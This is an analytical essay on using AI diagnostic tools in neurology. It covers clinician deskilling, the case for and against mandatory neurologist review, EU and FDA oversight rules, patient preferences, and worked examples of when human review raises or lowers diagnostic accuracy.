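A neurologist can correct an AI tool's mistakes only as long as she can still make the diagnosis without it. If she relies entirely on the software to read an EEG, signing the report does not make it more accurate.

A loss of skill would be hard to notice. In an invented example, software reads 1,000 EEGs and gets 50 wrong. A neurologist who learned on unmarked recordings catches 30 of the errors, while one who has always worked with the software catches 10. If neither overrules a correct reading, their reports are right 98% and 96% of the time. Both figures sound excellent, but the second neurologist gives twice as many patients a wrong result.

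More accurate software could make the problem worse for trainees. If it made only five errors in 1,000 recordings, a trainee might read for months without seeing one, and would have little chance to learn what its errors look like. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* similarly suggests that people who learn ultrasound only with AI may never become skilled enough without it to notice when it is wrong, although the review found no direct evidence that this has happened to sonographers.

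In the mammogram study, the most experienced radiologists were the best at resisting the AI's wrong suggestions. They had presumably learned most of their skills without AI. A radiologist who has worked with AI for 20 years may not resist its mistakes as well, so hospitals shouldn't assume that experience will protect against them as much in the future.

Early use of AI doesn't have to weaken a student's judgement, though. Among the students He and colleagues tested with the AI switched on, those who had trained on marked scans rejected its right answers in 15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the others. Both groups rejected about two thirds of its wrong answers. But an expert had explained the markings to the students who trained on them, which is very different from leaving a trainee alone with the software.

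Khan's own fellowship restricted AI-assisted EEG reading until trainees had learned the core skills, and he runs his programme the same way. This is sensible, but nobody seems to have tested it against the alternatives, and it doesn't help neurologists who qualified long ago. They also need some regular practice without the software, which they could get by writing down their own reading before seeing the AI's. There is only weak evidence, however, that doing so makes the final answer more accurate.

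EEG departments can find out what preserves clinicians' skill because they keep old recordings. A department could set aside a few hundred recordings whose diagnosis has been settled by later events or an expert panel, and have every neurologist and trainee read some of them each year without the software. Falling scores would give early warning of declining skill, and the test would not deprive any patient of the software's help. Physical examinations leave no such archive. To check how well a trainee tests reflexes, for example, a senior neurologist would have to watch the test and then repeat it herself.

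## Arguments for and against requiring a neurologist's review

A neurologist who has kept her skill can correct an AI's mistake only if she sees the case. In Pharmacy Times' *How to Use AI Tools in Neurology Without Compromising Clinical Judgment* (2026), the neurologist James Bateman said that everyone he knew was advocating a clinician in the loop. A stricter requirement is a neurologist in the loop, meaning that a neurologist reviews a diagnosis, and can change it, before anyone acts on it.

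A hospital or a law could require a neurologist to review every diagnosis that a general clinician makes with AI, or only selected cases, such as those in which the clinician's diagnosis differs from the tool's. It could instead require only an audit of outcomes, in which a neurologist compares a sample of past diagnoses with what later happened to the patients. An audit does not involve the neurologist in the original decision, because the clinician has already acted. People who argue about "human oversight" often don't say which of these they mean.

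### Findings the tool never receives

One argument for requiring review is that a diagnosis depends on the findings behind it, and a neurologist's examination can provide findings that the tool never receives, such as the true state of a reflex that the family doctor tested badly. By this argument, a neurologist should see the case before anyone acts on the diagnosis.

Bateman, who runs a memory clinic in Virginia, holds a version of this view. He warns that an algorithm given unreliable data may produce a plausible answer, and he thinks expert clinicians have a critical role in finding the fault. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that software is unlikely to take over history-taking and examination soon, because these combine thinking, talking and movement in a single activity that depends on the examiner's skill. They expect people to keep doing the less consistent parts of the examination,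 while algorithms use data from scans and standardised scales.

The best argument against requiring a neurologist's review comes from figures cited by its supporters. In one study of 46 patients with damage in one part of a cerebral hemisphere, the neurological examination correctly identified only 61%. For nerve root damage in the lower back, the specificity of reflex testing ranged from 60% to 93%. At 60%, 40 of every 100 people without the damage would have an abnormal result. A neurologist who repeats the examination may therefore add a second unreliable measurement to the first.

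The examination is still worth doing, because several findings together are more reliable than one. But this is an argument for requiring a neurologist's review only if the neurologist examines the patient, or at least questions them. A neurologist who just reads and signs the family doctor's note has the same findings as the tool. The argument therefore supports requiring an appointment, which costs far more than having a neurologist sign a note and is hard to justify for every patient with a headache.

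A family doctor can also collect some of the missing findings if someone tells her what to look for, and a good medical record can show the patient's baseline.

### Choosing what to do after the diagnosis

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia studies how doctors decide on tests and treatment. In a 2026 article republished by NDTV, he argues that AI is less suited to these decisions than to diagnosis. His argument comes down to this:

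1. After a diagnosis, a doctor often has several reasonable options.
2. Which of them is best depends on the patient's other illnesses, wishes and fears.
3. A doctor who knows the patient understands these better than an AI does.
4. The doctor should therefore guide the decision, even if the AI made the diagnosis.

Parsons describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing prostate cancer. One is otherwise healthy and chooses treatment because he can't bear to leave a cancer untreated. The other has advanced heart failure, which is the more immediate threat, and his doctor recommends monitoring the cancer. Neurologists face similar choices. A violinist with mild Parkinson's disease may want levodopa as soon as her hand slows down, while a retired man with the same symptoms may prefer to wait.

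The strongest reply comes from a randomised trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025). It included 92 doctors, most in internal medicine, six in family medicine and none in neurology. They had an hour to work through five written cases based on real patients, receiving the information in stages. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their ordinary sources.

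Doctors with GPT-4 scored 43.0% of the available points, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between doctors and cases, the gain was 6.5 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 2.7 to 10.2. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so there was no sign that the doctors improved on it, although the true difference could be several points in either direction.

The marking favoured long answers, because doctors gained points for good ideas and lost none for bad ones. When the researchers adjusted for length, the improvement in scores fell to 3.7 points. They also judged that about 7.5% of answers in each group could have led to severe harm, so the higher scores did not clearly mean safer decisions.

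The trial is good evidence that an LLM can help with management. It is a poor test of Parsons's point about knowing the patient, because the text contained everything anyone could know about these patients. Answers also earned marks for agreeing with a panel of experts, which is an awkward measure for decisions that may have no single right answer.

Later evidence is mixed. In the Boston study, independent doctors preferred the clinicians' plans to AMIE's. The AI tool in the University of Birmingham's report improved clinicians' decisions but did not measurably improve their patients' health. Neither study tested what a neurologist's review would have added.

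Even if Parsons is right, the doctor who knows the patient best is often her family doctor. A neurologist has the advantage when judging the options requires specialist knowledge, such as deciding whether nerve damage is severe enough to justify the risks of immune treatment. This supports having a neurologist review such cases, but only weakly supports requiring it for every case.

### Someone has to answer for the decision

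When a diagnosis is wrong, the patient is owed an explanation, and software cannot take responsibility for giving one, so a person must answer for the diagnosis. In a difficult neurological case, that person should be a neurologist, because it seems unfair to hold somebody responsible for an error she could not have recognised.

Clinicians widely accept the first part of this argument. Bateman said that clinicians remain responsible for their decisions and diagnoses. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025) quotes a clinician who compared AI to a CT scanner, saying that nobody would blame the scanner but everyone would hold the doctor responsible for interpreting the scan.

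The comparison with a scanner has a weakness, because a doctor interprets the scanner's picture, while a diagnostic AI supplies the interpretation as well. If a neurologist has neither the time nor the findings to check the AI's interpretation, her signature gives the patient someone to blame without making an error less likely. Another clinician in the same project would hold the AI accountable only if an employer had imposed it.

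These views about professional duty don't settle who would have to compensate an injured patient. The patient might have a claim against the family doctor, the neurologist who approved the diagnosis, the hospital or the software company. Epocrates' report on AI working without clinicians noted that liability rules are written for care that a human supervises. That gives a hospital a reason to want a doctor's name on each decision, whether or not the doctor's review improves it.

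#### The European duty of human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text adopted in 2024, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or overrule the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

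The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that AI in medical devices will have to meet these rules as well as the existing rules for devices. This had been unclear until a political agreement on 7 May 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* then amended the Act in July. High-risk AI in medical devices must comply from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The previous deadline was 2 August 2027, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

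The duty does not require a neurologist. A hospital could probably meet it by training a family doctor to oversee a particular tool competently. The rules for medical devices also depend on the manufacturer's intended use for the product, so they probably don't cover a doctor who types her findings into a general chatbot.

#### The American test of independent review

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a different question, which is whether it should regulate a piece of software as a medical device. Its current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. Software that advises clinicians is exempt if it meets four conditions:

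- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a brain scan or a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the clinician independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A tool that reads PET scans fails the first condition, so it remains a device. A program that lists possible diseases from typed symptoms and blood results might meet all four. Software that fails any of these conditions is not banned, but the FDA's rules for devices can apply to it. The guidance is not binding.

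The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition on independent review by stating who should use the software and for which patients, listing the information it needs, and explaining in plain language how to obtain it. It also recommends that they describe how they built and tested the software, and that the output flag missing or unexpected data. For the woman with the numb foot, a tool that prompted the clinician to enter the ankle reflexes on both sides, and explained how to test them, might prevent the false note that leads to its error.

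It is less clear whether a clinician who lacks the relevant knowledge can review a recommendation independently. The FDA's test depends on the software's intended user. In one of its examples, software suggests treatments for kidney failure, and the developer expects the clinician to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines behind the suggestions. An explanation that is good enough for a neurologist may therefore be inadequate in software intended for family doctors.

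A family doctor can do part of the review. Suppose the tool suggests chronic inflammatory demyelinating polyneuropathy because the patient's symptoms have progressed for more than eight weeks, her reflexes are reduced and her nerve signals are slow. The doctor can check each of these findings against the notes and look up the guideline. But the doctor can't easily tell whether the tool has overlooked a better explanation, such as POEMS syndrome, without having heard of it.

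The software could pass the FDA's test while the family doctor still depends on it for everything she doesn't know. The test concerns what the developer intends and provides, and the FDA says only that some developers may need to check whether users can manage the review. The doctor's dependence on the software is a stronger reason to involve a neurologist than the need for someone to blame. This reason applies to the cases she can't check, but she may not recognise them, so a clinic would have to name them in advance by disease, symptom or proposed treatment.

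### What patients want

Patients live with the consequences of a diagnosis, so their wishes should count. If they want a human to supervise the AI, a clinic has a reason to provide one.

Two small studies in neurology suggest that they do. Alves and colleagues held four online workshops in 2024 with 24 participants, including 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six clinicians. The others were technical experts, an ethicist and the people running the workshops. The participants with Parkinson's strongly preferred that clinicians oversee AI. One said that many people would find it very scary to have a machine make decisions about their health, but also expected AI to make diagnosis fairer because an algorithm has no prejudice. Another expected to trust AI more as it became more accurate.

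The second study comes from FutureNeuro, an Irish centre for brain research. For *AI in Neurological Health Care*, Bedenik, Fennelly and Bennett (2026) spoke to 15 people in two online focus groups. Eleven had a neurological condition and four had an affected relative. They supported AI provided it was strictly regulated and humans supervised it. For scans, they wanted clinicians to review the AI's readings until the technology's quality had been assured, so they did not necessarily want this review to be permanent.

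Participants also cared about speed. One parent had waited ten years for a son's diagnosis. Another participant pointed out that a struggling patient whose appointment is six months away may start to treat AI as the source of truth. One person with Parkinson's had asked an AI about involuntary movements and halved a drug dose before asking the neurologist whether that was all right. The neurologist agreed to try it, and the movements stopped. Changing the dose first could have ended badly, and a rule that lengthened the wait for a neurologist would probably lead more patients to take such risks.

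Neither group was typical of patients. The workshop participants with Parkinson's were recruited through one project member's contacts and had to have a basic understanding of AI. In Ireland, 11 of the 15 participants had a degree or similar qualification, and several were active in patient advocacy.

Rai, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools*, found less emphasis on supervision in 80 interviews, mostly about psychiatric conditions. Only 12 people, none of them among the 20 adolescents, said their trust depended on the tools supporting clinicians rather than replacing them. However, the researchers counted who raised the point in a broad conversation, so the other 68 may have been focused on other topics.

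The best reply to the argument from patients' wishes is that these studies did not measure what patients would give up for supervision. Most people would probably accept a neurologist's review if it had no drawbacks for them. The studies did not test whether patients would wait 50 days for it, or whether a family doctor's supervision would be enough. They support having a responsible human involved, but they do not show that patients would insist on a neurologist in every case.

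### When a review makes the answer worse

The first objection to requiring a neurologist's review is that it can lower accuracy. People working with a more accurate AI often do worse than the AI alone, as in Vaccaro's review and Goh's trial.

A review improves accuracy only if:

wrong answers × share she corrects > right answers × share she spoils

Suppose a tool diagnoses 1,000 patients and is right about 900. A neurologist reviews the diagnoses, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 8% of the right answers. She corrects 50 diagnoses and wrongly changes 72, so 878 patients end up with the right one. If the tool had been right about only 800, she would have corrected 100 and wrongly changed 64, raising the total to 836. The same neurologist's review can therefore increase the number of correct diagnoses when the tool is less accurate and reduce it when the tool is more accurate.

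These numbers are invented, but the family doctors who edited AMIE's notes also worsened its lists of diagnoses more often than they improved them.

The objection is weaker if the neurologist examines the patient. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although some do much more harm than others. A neurologist who catches five missed cases of spinal cord compression but wrongly relabels ten migraines as tension headaches lowers the accuracy, yet does her patients a great deal of good.

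### Review in ninety seconds

A neurologist who has an hour to review 40 cases can spend 90 seconds on each. She can't question a patient or read a long record in that time. If the tool is usually right, she will probably start to approve its answers after a glance, and the review becomes a formality.

The FDA accepts a version of this argument. It says that software for urgent decisions does not meet the test of independent review, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the basis of the advice. It adds that urgency increases automation bias, which can lead people to follow wrong advice or fail to act because nothing prompted them. It supports this claim with a single conference paper, published by an aeronautics institute in 2004. The lung clot study is more relevant, but it could not show whether its radiologists had become less careful.

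Some quick reviews may still be worthwhile. Au Yeung and colleagues describe a man of 65 who reached hospital at three in the morning with weakness and difficulty speaking. Software processed his scans in less than ten seconds and reported a blocked artery and brain tissue that doctors might still save. A neurologist reviewed the report and the images, and the man received clot-dissolving treatment within 30 minutes of arriving. In a second patient, the software found a blocked artery but no tissue left to save. The neurologist checked the original images and agreed that the treatment was unlikely to help.

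These reviews were practical because the question was narrow and the evidence was on the screen. But the neurologist agreed with the software both times, so the cases can't show whether such a quick check would catch an error. A hospital could test this by adding old cases with known errors to the neurologist's queue and counting how many she catches. If she misses most of them, the hospital should give her fewer cases or more time.

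### Where there is no neurologist

Compulsory review protects a patient only if a neurologist is available to do it. Otherwise, the clinician has to ignore the rule, delay treatment or stop using the tool. Similarly, participants in the Irish focus groups thought that AI could be vital in making up for the radiologists Ireland is losing to emigration.

Requiring a review would burden neurologists far more in low-income countries than in high-income ones. Suppose that each year one person in 100 receives a new neurological diagnosis made with AI, and that a review takes ten minutes. High-income countries average one neurologist for every 17,800 people, according to the WHO, so each neurologist would have 178 reviews a year, or about 30 hours of work. Low-income countries average one for every 2.5 million, so each would have 25,000 reviews, or nearly 4,200 hours of work. That is more than twice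 a normal working year, not counting time with her own patients.

This is the most persuasive objection to reviewing every case, but it doesn't justify using a tool without any checks. If no specialist ever sees the patients, the tool may keep missing a treatable disease without anyone noticing. It may also be less accurate for these patients because its developers trained it on patients from richer countries. And a government could treat the software as a reason not to train neurologists, although Zambia's programme shows that a country can start to produce its own within a few years.

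An audit would be much more manageable. Thoroughly checking one in 100 of the 25,000 diagnoses, at an hour each, would take the neurologist 250 hours a year. She could spend some of her remaining time answering questions by message about selected patients.

### Which arguments support which kind of review

| Argument | What it best supports |
|---|---|
| The neurologist gathers missing findings | An examination in selected cases |
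| Management has no single right answer | A decision by a doctor who knows the patient, with a neurologist for specialist treatments |
| Someone must answer for the decision | A named clinician in every case, who need not be a neurologist |
| Patients want supervision | A clinician in every case, and closer review while a tool is new |
| Review can lower accuracy | Selected cases, with an audit to show where review helps |
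| Hurried review becomes a formality | Fewer cases, with more time for each |
| Neurologists are scarce | Audits, with advice on selected cases |

The earlier example of 1,000 patients shows why it matters which cases the neurologist reviews. When she reviewed all of them, she corrected 50 wrong diagnoses but changed 72 right ones to wrong. Suppose she reviews only 200, chosen because of red flags, low confidence or a disagreement between the doctor and the tool, and these contain 60 of the tool's 100 errors. She would then correct 30 diagnoses and make about 11 right ones wrong. With a fifth of the work, she would raise the number of right diagnoses from 900 to 919.

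The gain from review depends on which patients the clinic selects. If it picked 200 at random, about 20 would have a wrong diagnosis. The neurologist would correct 10 of those but change about 14 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

Selection also leaves 40 errors among the 800 patients whom no neurologist sees. To look for them, the clinic could audit a random sample of 100 of these patients, which would contain about five errors. That is too few for a precise error rate, but perhaps enough to show that the clinic keeps missing the same disease. The clinic could then add that disease to its list for review. If the neurologist also audited the reviewed cases, the clinic could see how many diagnoses her changes had corrected and how many they had made wrong.

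Reviewing every case of a particular kind is still sometimes worthwhile. A clinic could do this for the first few months after it buys a tool, as the Irish participants wanted for scans, and then review fewer cases if the results are good. For a diagnosis such as ALS, the clinic should probably never stop reviewing every case. The disease is rare enough for a neurologist to examine every patient suspected of having it, and a family doctor who wrongly tells a patient she has an incurable disease can't undo the harm by correcting the record a month later.
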